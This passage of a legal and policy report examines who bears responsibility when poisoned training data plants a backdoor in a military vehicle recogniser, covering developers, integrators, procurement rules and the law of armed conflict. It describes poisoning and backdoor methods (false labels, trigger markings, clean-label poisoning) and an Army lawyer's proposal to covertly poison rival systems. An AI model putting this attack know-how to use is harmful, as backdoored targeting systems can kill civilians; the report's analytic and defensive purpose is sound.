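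A separate Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, addresses poisoning more explicitly. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes the poisoning of training data, fine-tuning data and the document collections that language models search. But it covers only contractors that supply "frontier" models, meaning large models that the Secretary has designated as significant for national security. The vehicle recogniser's developer would probably also fall outside that group.

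None of this was law by mid-November. The Senate's version of the 2027 act failed a procedural vote in July by 50 votes to 46, because such a motion normally needs 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), on 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and the Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

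### Companies and the law of armed conflict

The rules that govern an attack give a developer fewer duties than its influence over the model might suggest. Sari and Evans (2026) studied the British position in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. The Geneva Conventions bind states, so a company that trains a recogniser has no direct duty to ensure that an army can use it lawfully, and Article 36 does not require the company to carry out a weapons review. If the company funds a system itself, the state's duty to review it begins only when the state decides to acquire it, by which time the model has already been trained.

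The law affects companies indirectly. Britain accepts that it must ensure that everyone within its jurisdiction, including AI developers, respects the Conventions. It can refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the product to commit serious violations. When a company acts on the ministry's instructions or under its control, the company's conduct may count as the state's. Under international guidelines for business, companies should also respect the law of armed conflict, but these guidelines are voluntary.

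Most of these rules apply when someone uses or sells a system, not when its developer chooses the data. Sari and Evans describe the result as a gap between innovation and obligation, because industry has most of the technical knowledge while government has the legal duties and the authority to interpret them. Companies have reasons to close the gap themselves, since a law-abiding army should not buy a product that it cannot lawfully use. But most British AI companies are small, many have no in-house lawyer, and investors reward speed. Palantir accepts responsibility for ensuring that its products are "informed" by its customers' legal obligations, but Sari and Evans note that this is not necessarily a promise that the products will comply.

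Sari and Evans propose that the government decide what the law requires of a given system, turn those requirements into performance standards and give them to industry early. JSP 936, the British directive on dependable AI, instead tells developers to obtain their own legal advice on the framework that applies to their products. Sari and Evans object that a company can't decide for Britain what the country's obligations are.

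Developers do need governments to set legal standards on questions such as how certain an operator must be before a strike. Data poisoning is different, because a developer needs no advice on the law of war to know that a truck labelled "armoured vehicle" is an error. The lack of such standards would be a poor excuse for a developer that never looked at its own training pictures.

### Whether a developer could commit a war crime

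Developer liability interests lawyers because a developer may settle in advance how a weapon will behave, which used to depend more on soldiers. McFarland and McCormack (2014), in *Mind the Gap*, asked whether the developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. They identified an obstacle in the timing, since a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, while developers often finish their work in peacetime, perhaps years before anyone uses the weapon. This obstacle is smaller for a model that its developer keeps updating during a war. It may also matter less for an accomplice, who can give help before the main crime takes place.

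Bo (2024) argues in *Are Programmers In or Out of Control?* that programmers' control over a system begins in development and can extend to its behaviour in use. On her view, programmers can be held responsible if they were able to understand and foresee the risk of a crime, and the time between writing the program and the strike does not automatically protect them. Data poisoning makes this control harder to establish because the adversary has secretly changed what the model learns. A programmer may have foreseen that public data can contain poison without being able to foresee which vehicles the model would get wrong.

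Control can link a programmer to the deaths, but a conviction also requires a guilty state of mind. Carelessness does not meet that requirement, whether the accused is a colonel or an engineer. The vehicle recogniser's developer believed that its model could tell trucks from armour, and its tests supported that belief. An engineer who carelessly failed to check the labels did not expect civilian deaths or knowingly accept the risk of them.

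Treating the engineer as an accomplice does not solve the problem. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. British law makes it an offence to aid a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, and Sari and Evans warn that individuals at companies supplying AI to British forces could be criminally liable for helping with a disproportionate attack. But in the vehicle recogniser case, an honest operator committed no war crime, so the developer's staff could not have assisted one.

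The position changes if someone at the developer knew about the poisoning. An employee who planted the images so that soldiers would kill civilians could be guilty even though the soldiers were innocent, because the statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else. He would then be the adversary or be working for him. A manager who discovered the backdoor later and kept quiet to protect sales might be easier to charge with fraud than with a war crime. But each further strike that he knew the backdoor was likely to cause would make it harder for him to claim he had not accepted the result. The court could not try the company itself because it has jurisdiction only over individuals.

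### Limits to the developer's responsibility

A company that trains a general-purpose model may object that it never set out to build anything for war and can't check billions of documents against every use a buyer might think of. This is a good defence for a developer that publishes its weights and has no dealings with the armed forces, because it neither knows about the targeting system nor profits from it. Section 1513 would not apply to it either, since it has no agreement with the Pentagon. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. The defence is much weaker for these companies because they know who the customer is, even if they don't know each task.

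A developer that knows its customer still can't retrain a model from the beginning. The House Armed Services Committee text sets a goal of making new AI systems available on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of their public release. It calls for adversarial tests and supply chain assessments during that process, but the developer will have collected its training data long before. The Pentagon would then have to accept whatever screening the developer did for its commercial customers, or persuade developers to screen everything to a military standard in advance. If it accepted the commercial screening, a developer that had been open about that screening could fairly argue that the Pentagon had accepted the remaining risk.

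A developer may fine-tune a model on classified footage that its staff mostly cannot inspect, for missions that nobody describes to them. It would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for poison in that footage, but not knowing the mission does not excuse neglecting the public data it chose earlier. The developer could also refuse to guarantee a model whose final training data it could not examine, or at least state in writing that it had not examined the data.

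The hardest question is whether a developer should be strictly liable, meaning that it pays even when it did everything reasonable. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a company screened its data well, which outsiders can hardly tell. It would also encourage precautions that appear in no official guidance. But no precaution stops every attack, and the damage after a failed strike could exceed everything a small company owns. Some suppliers might leave the market, and the armed forces would then depend on fewer models, so each successful backdoor would affect more of the forces.

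It is uncertain how many companies would leave defence work. Congress and the Pentagon already worry that ordinary cybersecurity rules could drive companies away, as the suspension of CMMC's second phase suggests. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed grants to help small businesses and companies new to defence pay for certification. These measures show that officials take the cost of compliance seriously, but they do not show that companies have left because of it. Liability for deaths would also be a very different burden from the price of an audit.

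A duty of reasonable care avoids much of the risk that strict liability poses to suppliers and still gives developers a reason to check their data. A court could count a missing provenance record against the developer, since only the developer could have kept one. That would answer part of the case for strict liability, because developers could no longer benefit from having no records. Whether the developer would pay also depends on its contract warranties and any immunity it has as a military contractor.

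### Open data, government footage and retraining

The developer's defence is weakest in route (a), because it chose the open data, could examine every picture and could leave out a suspicious source without anyone's permission. If it trained on 100,000 pictures without sampling each source, it skipped an easy check that would probably have exposed the false labels. A developer that sampled carefully, kept records and warned its customer about the gaps has a much stronger defence, especially if the adversary spread the images across many sites or used clean-label poisoning, which leaves no false labels to find.

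On route (b), the government supplied the poisoned footage, and the developer's responsibility depends on what it could see. If its engineers could view the footage freely, they should have sampled it as they would any other source and reported the false labels. Receiving files from the government doesn't establish who edited them. If secrecy rules kept the engineers from looking, the developer's main duty was to warn the government that nobody at the company had checked the footage. Footage from an ally can fall between these two cases. A British company training on Ukrainian footage might be able to examine it inside the secure perimeter, but would have to finish its checks and notes before leaving.

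The developer has its best defence on route (c), where it delivered a clean model that the integrator later retrained on poisoned field data. Some duties can continue after delivery. If the developer built the update tool and designed it to accept the model's own outputs as labels, it helped create the opening the adversary used. It should also have given the integrator a protected copy of the original weights and a set of test pictures to run after each update. If it provided both and had no part in the retraining, the integrator, not the developer, had the chance to keep the 300 frames out.

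## The case for holding the integrator responsible

On route (c) in the vehicle recogniser case, the integrator could probably have found the poison with about half an hour's work a week. Suppose it retrains the model weekly on 5,000 new frames of drone footage, and the adversary has spread 300 poisoned frames over twelve weeks, 25 to a batch. An employee who looks at 200 random frames from one batch, at ten seconds each, has about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one truck labelled "armoured vehicle". If the employee does this every week, the chance of seeing none in all twelve weeks is less than one in 100,000. Putting all the poison in one batch would not help the adversary, because that week's sample would contain about twelve false labels. The employee might take one false label for an honest mistake, and grainy pictures would lower the odds, but the check takes little time.

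The integrator also influences the other routes, because it usually chooses the model and decides which data feeds to connect. If an adversary had a 1 per cent chance a year of corrupting each of the 179 sources that fed US Central Command's version of Maven in 2024, independently of the others, he would have an 83 per cent chance of corrupting at least one that year. The sources need not look like weapons data. In AFCEA's *Securing the Artificial Intelligence Supply Chain May Require an Abundance of AI*, Rob Carey, a former chief information officer of the US Navy, recalls being warned before going to Iraq that someone might break into his unit's blood supply database and change the records. The integrator should know which systems use such a database because it made the connections, while the people who maintain the database may not.

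The government customer may know much less about the finished system than the integrator does. Toh describes a memo about a battlefield communications system that Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building. In the memo, the US Army's chief technology officer called the system a "black box" and found that the Army could not control who had access to what. The Army now says it has mitigated these problems.

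### A contract on both sides

The integrator is often the prime contractor, which means it holds the contract with the government and the developer is its subcontractor. The government normally has no contract with a subcontractor, so it holds the prime contractor to the agreed standard whoever did the work. The prime contractor protects itself by putting matching terms, called flow-down clauses, into its subcontracts. An integrator in this position is therefore the only party that can make demands of the developer under one contract and owes the government a working system under another.

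The Pentagon checks whether its larger contractors manage their suppliers properly. Under a Department of Defense (DoD) memorandum, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 44*, an official decides whether to review the purchasing system of a contractor whose sales to the government are likely to exceed $50 million in the next year. The contractor must include every required clause in its subcontracts, choose responsible suppliers and supervise their work. If the Pentagon makes a final finding of serious weaknesses, the contractor has 45 days to correct them or submit an acceptable plan, and under some contracts the Pentagon will withhold payments. A contractor that raises its subcontractors' share above 70 per cent of the total cost after winning the contract must report this and confirm that it still adds value.

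A standard safety clause might already cover a poisoned recogniser. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*, a contractor must notify the government within 72 hours of having credible information about a deficiency in a system that may cause a death. The definition is not limited to the deaths of American personnel. The prime must give notice even if the fault lies in a subcontractor's product, and within five working days it must send a chronology and identify the affected items as far as it knows them. An integrator that kept no record of which units ran which version of the model could not give commanders a useful list. However, the clause was written with physical equipment in mind, and the 72 hours do not begin until someone has found evidence of the backdoor.

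### The rules on counterfeit electronic parts

The closest American precedent for poisoned data is probably the set of procurement rules on counterfeit electronic parts, such as used chips that a dealer sells as new. Congress ordered the Pentagon to act against these parts in Section 818 of the defence authorisation act for 2012. Like poisoned data, they can enter far down the supply chain and reach a weapon through the prime contractor.

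The rules first limit where a contractor can buy parts. If a part is still in production or in stock with a trusted seller, the contractor must get it from the original manufacturer, a supplier authorised by the manufacturer, or a supplier that buys only from these. If none of them can provide it, the contractor may use industry standards to approve another supplier, but is then responsible for the authenticity of that supplier's parts. A contractor that has to buy elsewhere must promptly notify the government and inspect, test and authenticate the part.

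Contractors that are neither the manufacturer nor an authorised supplier must be able to trace a part from its original manufacturer to the point where the government accepts the product. If they cannot, they must test the part themselves. They must keep the records and show them to the government on request.

The DFARS clause *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023) also requires contractors to run a system for finding counterfeits, with trained staff, inspections and methods for resolving suspicions quickly. A contractor that suspects a counterfeit must quarantine the part and report it to the contracting officer and to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, a shared alert system that other contractors must check. The contractor may not return the part to the seller until someone has shown that it is authentic, which stops the seller from passing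 it to another customer.

The contractor normally bears the cost of replacing a counterfeit and repairing the equipment. The DFARS section *Costs related to counterfeit electronic parts and suspect counterfeit electronic parts* makes these costs "unallowable", so a contractor whose payment depends on its costs cannot charge them to the government. It can escape this only by meeting three conditions:

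- The Pentagon has reviewed and approved its detection system.
- The government supplied the part, or the contractor bought it under the rules on sources.
- The contractor discovered the problem and gave written notice within 60 days.

The main duties survived the recent overhaul of US procurement rules. On 1 February 2026 the Pentagon replaced the relevant part of the DFARS through a class deviation, under which contracting officers must use new text instead of the published regulation. The new text keeps the January 2023 versions of both counterfeit clauses and still refers to the cost rule by its number. The codified *246.870-2 Policy* (2026), dated 7 May, contains the same order of suppliers. Formal rulemaking is to follow, but Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the first four proposals for the government-wide rules, published on 23 June, did not include the parts on costs, subcontracting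 or quality.

The duty to run a detection system has large gaps. Among prime contractors, it covers only those subject to the Cost Accounting Standards, federal accounting rules that mainly affect large contractors, and the Pentagon leaves it out of contracts reserved for small businesses. Where the duty applies, it extends to subcontractors "at all tiers", even those that sell commercial items, according to a Pentagon statement quoted in *DoD Issues Final Counterfeit DFARS Rule*, a guide from the trade association ECIA.

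The overhaul may have widened another gap. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, a guide for defence contractors, describes a new convention under which a clause applies to purchases of commercial products only if the instructions for using it mention them. The instructions for the clause on sources mention commercial products, but those for the detection clause do not. A data rule drafted like the detection clause could fail to cover an integrator that licenses its targeting software to the Pentagon as a commercial product.

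### How far a rule for chips fits data

The current rules do not cover training data. The Pentagon's final rule (DoD, 2014) limits its definition of a counterfeit to electronic parts, meaning chips, other components and circuit assemblies. Congress or the Pentagon would have to write a new rule to cover data, and copying the old one would leave a serious gap.

A counterfeit is a part that someone has knowingly misrepresented as authentic. Some poisoned data fits this description. For example, an attacker might swap the picture at an expired web address. Checking the picture against a recorded fingerprint of the original would expose the swap, much as tracing a chip back to its factory would expose a forgery.

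A false label is different because it can be attached to a real picture that comes from the named source and has accurate records of everyone who handled it. This could happen if a bribed annotator at an approved company labels a truck "armoured vehicle". A model that its developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data can also be genuine and have accurate records. The counterfeit rules treat the original manufacturer as the safest source, and contractors do not have to pass the clause on sources down to that manufacturer. Applied to AI, the rules would put a model bought directly from its developer in the most trusted category, although on route (a) the poison enters at the developer.

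Testing is also less reliable for models than for chips. A contractor that cannot trace a chip can inspect it under existing industry standards. Inspection can also miss a compromised chip. Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal told AFCEA that a careful attacker will build in a delay so that the hardware behaves normally until the vetting is over. But the rules were designed for fakes that inspection can usually expose. Backdoored models are normally hard to detect, because clean tests cannot rule out an unknown trigger.

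The largest difference is in the repair. A technician can replace a counterfeit chip with a genuine one, but the effect of the 300 poisoned frames is spread through the recogniser's weights, so the integrator has to replace or retrain the whole model. The cost rule could still work, because it covers "rework or corrective action" and retraining is a form of rework. But the bill might include the cost of withdrawing the model from every unit that uses it.

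The reporting duties carry over best to training data. One integrator's alert about a poisoned dataset could help every other company that trained on it. Quarantine would mean keeping the bad frames out of training while preserving them as evidence. A data rule could also include a safe harbour for contractors that make timely and accurate disclosures. JD Supra's *FAR Council Proposes Rule Restricting Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) describes one in a proposed government-wide rule on certain semiconductors.

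### An inventory of models and datasets

An alert is useful only to companies that know what their systems contain. A software bill of materials lists an ordinary program's components, so a user who hears of a flaw in one can check whether the program includes it. An AI bill of materials would extend the list to models and data. For the vehicle recogniser, it would name the original model and its version, and each dataset with its source, its collection date and the company that labelled it. Every retraining batch would add an entry.

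The list could also contain a fingerprint of each picture, a short code calculated from the file. At 32 bytes a picture, the fingerprints for all 100,000 would take up about 3.2 megabytes. If investigators later identified a poisoned picture, the integrator could search for its fingerprint without having seen the training set, which would be particularly useful for secret footage. The search would find only exact copies, however, because resizing a picture changes the code.

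The Pentagon's current quality rules require traceability for chips but no comparable inventory for datasets. The framework due under section 1513 must cover training data and could require such an inventory. Some people in the industry want similar openness. Joel Krooswyk, a technology chief at the software company GitLab, told AFCEA that suppliers should offer full traceability of components and share their sources and methods with the final user.

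An inventory records what data went into a model but doesn't show whether that data was sound. Until someone discovered the 300 images, their entries would look like all the others. A detailed inventory could also show an adversary which public sources are worth poisoning next, so it would need to be protected. It is most useful after poisoned data is discovered, when the integrator has to work out within days which systems are affected.

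### When the integrator cannot see inside the model

An integrator may object that it has neither the training data nor the weights. It may send pictures to a model on the developer's computers and receive labels in return, or install a sealed copy. Either way, it cannot sample the training pictures for false labels or keep an earlier version in reserve. It can test the model with its own pictures, but those tests would probably not reveal a backdoor. If it had to guarantee that the training data is clean, it would in effect be insuring data it cannot inspect.

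This is a good defence against the charge that the integrator was careless with the data, but it does not cover the choice of model. The integrator could have asked the developer to state what it had checked, preferred a supplier that allowed inspection, or told the government in writing that nobody outside the developer had seen the training set. An integrator that did none of these things prevented the government from weighing the risk.

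A developer may also refuse the terms the integrator needs to pass down. Toh writes that a handful of companies dominate the markets for intelligence and defence AI, so an integrator that rejects one developer may have few alternatives. Anthropic refused terms from the Pentagon itself in 2026, and an integrator has far less bargaining power. Under the counterfeit rules, if a subcontractor rejects the clause on sources, the prime must notify the government and test the parts. But this requirement does not apply when the subcontractor is the original manufacturer, and a model's developer is in effect its original manufacturer.

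A rule for data should remove that exemption, at least for models used in targeting. It should also require the integrator to report a developer's refusal before signing the subcontract, while the government can still insist, accept the risk or choose another model. Standard terms would help because a developer would find it harder to reject a clause that appeared in every contract. Toh notes that section 6602 of the 2026 defence act directs the intelligence agencies to draft model terms on technical data rights but does not require their use.

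Sometimes the integrator does not choose the model. The Pentagon has its own agreements with several AI companies, and if it tells an integrator to use one of their models, much of the case for blaming the integrator on route (a) disappears, and the model starts to resemble government-furnished property.

### Who controls the update

Under route (a), an integrator that freely chose the recogniser should have asked where the pictures came from and run independent tests. If it did both, it was not careless. As prime contractor, it may still owe the government a replacement, and it can try to recover the cost from the developer. The value of the government's claim and of the integrator's depends on the remedies that remain after acceptance.

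The counterfeit rules suggest a sensible way to divide responsibility in route (b), where the poison is in government footage. When a contractor draws chips from government stock, the government is responsible for their authenticity and replaces any counterfeits free of charge. The contractor must still follow the rules on checking and traceability, but it can charge any required testing to the contract. Under the same approach, the government would pay the integrator to check its footage for false labels and remain responsible for any that a reasonable check misses. An integrator without clearance to view the footage would not have to check it, but it should make sure that the developer or the government has.

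The integrator is in the weakest position on route (c), because it picked the frames, decided whose labels to accept and released the new version. It also had both versions of the model and a live feed on which to compare them, which other parties may not have had. It could have run both versions on fresh footage and checked every vehicle whose label had changed from "truck" to "armoured vehicle". This comparison would miss the backdoor if no marked truck appeared in the footage, but it requires no knowledge of the marking. Palantir's statement that it is not responsible for the underlying data may be reasonable for a company that only displays other people's records. An integrator that turns those records into training data has made a choice about them, and can't disclaim responsibility for that choice in the same way.

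The integrator's best defence is that others controlled the retraining. The government may have ordered weekly updates and refused to pay for checks, or military analysts may have approved the labels and told the integrator to use them. If the enemy drove convincing decoys past the cameras, the integrator's own reviewers might have made the same mistake as the analysts. In these situations the government shares the blame or bears most of it, but the integrator still had a duty to warn that it was releasing updates without adequate checks.

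The three conditions in the cost rule would work fairly well here. Frames from military sensors would usually count as government-furnished, so the government would pay for the retraining if the integrator had an approved screening system and reported the poison within 60 days. An integrator with no such system would have to pay for the repair. But the rule covers only the cost of repair and provides nothing for the family of the people in the truck.

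## The case for holding the adversary who poisoned the data responsible

In the vehicle recogniser case, the government, the developer and the integrator all wanted a model that could tell trucks from armoured vehicles. Each may have been careless, but only the adversary wanted the model to misidentify marked trucks. People usually blame someone who causes harm on purpose more than those who failed to prevent it, just as they blame a burglar more than the householder who left a window open.

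The law of war generally allows armies to deceive each other and sabotage each other's equipment. An adversary who poisons training data can use this in his defence, saying that he only spoiled a dataset and that the government chose to fire. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute, examines this defence and argues that someone who tampers with an enemy's AI system can take on the legal duties of an attacker.

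### How tampering can become an attack

Additional Protocol I permits ruses of war. Armies have long used smoke against laser-guided bombs, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras and jammers against radar. If a bomb misses because of such a countermeasure and hits a house, the explosion still counts as part of the attack by the side that dropped the bomb. If data poisoning were just another countermeasure, a strike that it misdirected would also count as part of the attack by the side that launched the strike.

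Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Neither typing a false label nor sending malicious code to a power station is violent in itself, but cyber operations have led many lawyers to judge an act by its effects. On that reading, an operation that only changes data can be an attack if it kills or injures people or damages property.

On its own, this test would make people responsible for results that nobody could have predicted. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, therefore counts an operation as an attack if it *foreseeably* causes death, injury or damage. Kwik applies the same foreseeability standard to AI. A poisoner who can foresee that the enemy's system will misdirect its fire carries out an attack through that system.

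Whether poisoning counts as an attack matters because attackers have more duties. A party that is not attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, so it could not trigger an error that would obviously make a weapon fire indiscriminately in a crowded street. But only an attacker must take precautions such as verifying the target, and refrain from attacking if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If poisoning is only a countermeasure, the poisoner does not have to make that comparison.

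### What the poisoner wants from the error

Kwik sorts tampering strategies by what the adversary hopes to gain. The adversary may want a false positive, in which the system treats something as a target when it should not, or a false negative, in which it overlooks or spares a real target.

| Strategy | What the adversary wants | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The enemy's system fires on its own side | Yes |
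| Civilian false positive | The system fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire, no matter on what | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| False negative | The system overlooks or spares the adversary's forces | No, though a broad reading would include serious damage to military capacity |
| Random drop | The system becomes less accurate in general | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |

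A military false positive can be lawful, since enemy tanks are legitimate targets no matter whose missile hits them. The poisoner must still protect civilians nearby, for instance by triggering the error only when few are around. A civilian false positive is illegal and may be a war crime, but it can also help the poisoner, because an occupying army whose guns kill villagers may lose local support and withdraw the guns. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a later post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, Kwik imagines a market vendor handing out toy turtles that an occupier's sentry guns mistake for rifles. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have printed such a turtle, and Google's image classifier identified it as a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty. Kwik would treat handing out the turtles as an attack on the villagers.

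With an agnostic false positive, the adversary doesn't care whether the missile hits a bus or a tree, as long as it misses his tanks. Kwik does not accept this indifference as a defence. An adversary who makes a system detect nonexistent tanks in a town can expect some of the shots to hit civilians.

Poisoning that degrades a system's performance at random mainly serves to make its operators lose faith in it and take it out of service. The adversary usually can't predict which errors will follow, so this is often not an attack in the legal sense. But if convoys are driving through a city and he degrades a gun that protects them against ambushes, he can expect it to shoot some passers-by.

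Poisoning that causes false negatives makes a system less violent. Some lawyers would still call a severe case an attack because it damages the military capacity of the side using the system. Calling it an attack would change little in practice, since the adversary can easily take precautions when his tampering adds little danger to civilians.

### Why backdoors are the clearest case

Suppose an adversary poisons an enemy's model so that it becomes overconfident and fires too readily, but the enemy will not use it until next month, where and how it chooses. Kwik thinks the harm is probably too remote to count as foreseeable. The adversary may have failed to take constant care, but could not weigh civilian deaths against military advantage for a battle he knows nothing about. The delay also gives the enemy time to test its system, so it is fairer to leave the main duty with the enemy.

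Kwik considers backdoors the kind of tampering most likely to count as an attack, because the adversary controls when and where the error occurs. The adversary can see who is nearby before he shows the trigger. On this reasoning, displaying the marking is an attack, even if planting the images a year earlier might be too remote to count as one. A backdoor's design is also evidence of the adversary's intent. A model may become less accurate for many reasons, but if it makes one particular error whenever the trigger appears, somebody almost certainly intended that error.

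The argument from control is weaker when the adversary does not place the trigger himself, as with the ordinary file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The military equivalent might be a haulage firm's logo, which is on the roads every day. An adversary who chose it would not control when the error occurred, but he would know exactly who would be in danger. If he also knew that the enemy would use the model where the firm's trucks drive, that should be enough to make the harm foreseeable.

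### The Oslo Manual and Boothby's "parry"

The nearest existing rule is Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a nonbinding 2020 restatement of parts of the law of armed conflict by an international group of experts. Under it, a person who hacks into an enemy's remotely piloted or autonomous weapon and takes control becomes responsible for its use, to the extent of his control and for as long as he has it.

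Poisoning gives only partial control, and Kwik finds three situations of that kind in the Manual's commentary. The hacker is responsible if he knowingly makes the weapon strike a target, or a category of targets, of his choice. He is also responsible if he intends it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. But if he merely foresees that it will become indiscriminate, he has probably breached only the duties of care that bind everyone in a war. (The Manual is less tidy than this. It ties the last situation to the circumstances of the one before, in which the hacker does have a bad intention, so other readings are possible.)

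William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, makes a similar distinction using the term "parry". To parry is to turn violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one. Boothby argues that the person parrying a missile does not become the attacker, because they aren't trying to use it as their own weapon.

Kwik goes further than both and would give the adversary an attacker's duties whenever the adversary can foresee that the system will strike indiscriminately, even without wanting it to. He reasons that the force using the system often cannot detect the tampering until something goes wrong, so if the adversary has no duty to consider civilians, nobody may be able to protect them.

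That is a good reason for states to adopt such a rule, but it doesn't show that they have. The rule would also have strange results outside AI. Kwik recalls that false intelligence from Britain in the Second World War led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If foreseeing the harm were enough, Britain might count as the attacker of its own towns, even though Germany was bombing them.

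Jamming raises the same difficulty today. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* describes three drones that crossed into Latvia from Russia, one of which exploded at an oil storage facility. Latvia's foreign ministry protested to the Russian chargé d'affaires. The protest shows that the state whose weapon does the damage is not always the first to be blamed, though it doesn't settle who was legally responsible.

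Kwik's rule is easier to apply to poisoning than to jamming. An air defence crew may have only seconds to deflect a missile, so it would be harsh to expect them to work out where it will land. A poisoner can spend weeks deciding which pictures to corrupt and which marking to use, and has time to get legal advice.

Boothby responded to Kwik's work in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, August 2026), which he calls preliminary musings. He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy's AI-enabled weapon and uses it to cause harm. If the state merely deflects the weapon without choosing a specific new target, that would be difficult to call an attack. He leaves open the many situations between these two and hopes that a research project for which Kwik has won funding will clarify them. He did not endorse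 the foresight test. The two therefore seem to differ mostly over poison that makes a system unreliable. A backdoor that picks out one category of vehicle looks less like deflection, because the adversary has chosen what the system will strike.

### Whether a false label is perfidy

Some deceptions are illegal even in war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by making him believe that the law obliges him to protect someone, intending to betray that belief. The standard example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots. An adversary could attempt something similar with a backdoor that makes a recogniser label his tanks "civilian truck" when they carry a certain marking, so that they can get close before opening fire.

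In 2024 Kwik tentatively preferred the view that misleading only a machine is not perfidy. The treaty refers to inviting an enemy's confidence, and a machine has no confidence to betray because it just executes its programming. He thought the case for perfidy was easier to make if a human operator believed the label and cancelled a strike.

Two years later he argued the opposite with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei. Their Articles of War post, *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), concludes that an act can be perfidy even if no human is deceived. They say that the ban on perfidy exists to keep signals of protection reliable, and that a machine relies on such a signal in the relevant sense when it holds its fire because of it. If the ban required a deceived human, the army that worked hardest to make its systems spare medical convoys would be the easiest to ambush, and armies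 would have a reason to build systems that ignore the red cross. They would apply the ban even to a signal that looks like random noise, provided that the enemy designed it to make the system detect a protected convoy and then exploits the mistake to hurt people.

The later view is more convincing, because the people the tanks kill are no better off if their own software, rather than a person, accepted the label. The choice between the two views may not matter in the vehicle recogniser case, since a human operator reads the screen.

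The legal analysis depends more on what the screen shows. If the model reports nothing where a tank is standing, the backdoor works like camouflage, because nothing on the screen indicates protected status. If it reports a civilian truck and the tank escapes without anyone being killed, injured or captured, an essential element of Article 37 is missing. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese take a similar view of computer networks in Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025). They write that pretending to be a civilian network seems to be allowed for pure defence, but that misusing the Red Cross emblem is forbidden whatever the purpose and whether it deceives a person or a machine.

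A soldier wearing a pattern that confuses enemy cameras may not know whether they will classify him as a civilian, a medic or a bush. Kwik thinks this ignorance makes it harder to establish that he intended to abuse the law. An adversary who poisoned the training data with a false label such as "civilian truck" cannot claim the same ignorance, because he chose the label.

Kwik also considers an adversary who makes a system detect dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a military building, so that the other side calls off a strike. His first instinct is that this is not the crime of using human shields, because no real civilian is in danger, but he accepts that one could reasonably argue otherwise.

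### Conti's argument for poisoning enemy systems

In a 2025 Lieber Institute post, US Army lawyer Aaron Conti urges the United States to poison its rivals' military data. He would start in peacetime, through covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Using a compromised engineer inside the rival's AI programme would be the riskiest method but also the most likely to succeed. Poisoned data takes far fewer resources to plant than to find. If the rival keeps using the damaged system, it will make more mistakes, and if it stops trusting the system, it may have to go back to slower human decisions.

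Conti recommends the principles of the law of war as a guide for such operations in peacetime, though he does not claim that the law binds them then. He says planners should corrupt models that identify military vehicles, leave civilian systems alone, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He concedes that a misidentification could later lead to physical destruction. He also warns that if a corrupted system harms civilians, the rival may try to blame the United States, especially if it finds signs of interference. Conti treats this chiefly as a danger to America's reputation, and he expects careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns prepared in advance to reduce it.

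On Kwik's test, the blame might be deserved. Conti's case is strongest for a backdoor that hides American tanks from enemy drones, which puts few civilians at risk. But he also counts misfires among the benefits of poisoning. If planners could foresee that a misfired missile would hit civilians, the rival's accusation would have merit. Conti also doesn't discuss the problem of secrecy. An agency that learned its poison was killing civilians could not warn the system's users without revealing what it had done.

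### Whether anyone could hold the adversary to account

Conti says that poison planted by a human agent is nearly impossible to attribute, and presents this as an advantage. For the family in the vehicle recogniser case, it is the main weakness of blaming the adversary, because the guiltiest party may also be the one whom no investigator can name. Even if someone finds the bribed annotator, the adversary's state is responsible only if the annotator was acting for it, for example on its instructions. If a hobbyist corrupts public data as a prank, no state is involved.

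Evidence of what the poisoner knew and intended will often be missing too. Kwik admits that it may be secret or that the adversary may have destroyed it. He suggests inferring intent from the technical features of the tampering, and urges governments to keep good records because probably only they can examine what went wrong in their systems. However, a government that carelessly bombed a civilian truck would have a motive to blame an enemy backdoor, so its own analysis would persuade few people unless outside experts could inspect the model.

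Kwik answers that he wrote mainly for belligerents who act in good faith and want to know their duties beforehand. His framework would make little difference to an adversary who wants civilians to die, since deliberately causing their deaths is illegal on any view. It could influence a commander who only wants to make the enemy waste missiles and has not considered whether civilians are driving the trucks that would be hit.

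Timing is another problem, because the adversary, like a developer, may finish his work years before an armed conflict begins and the law of war applies. The rules on the use of force between states may not cover planting the poison either. Boothby argues in an Articles of War post that a state does not use force merely by taking non-forceful steps, harmless to third countries, to limit another state's ability to use AI-enabled force against it. The problem largely disappears if the adversary later displays the trigger during a war, since the law of war then applies to that act, but it remains if the poison takes effect without further action from him.

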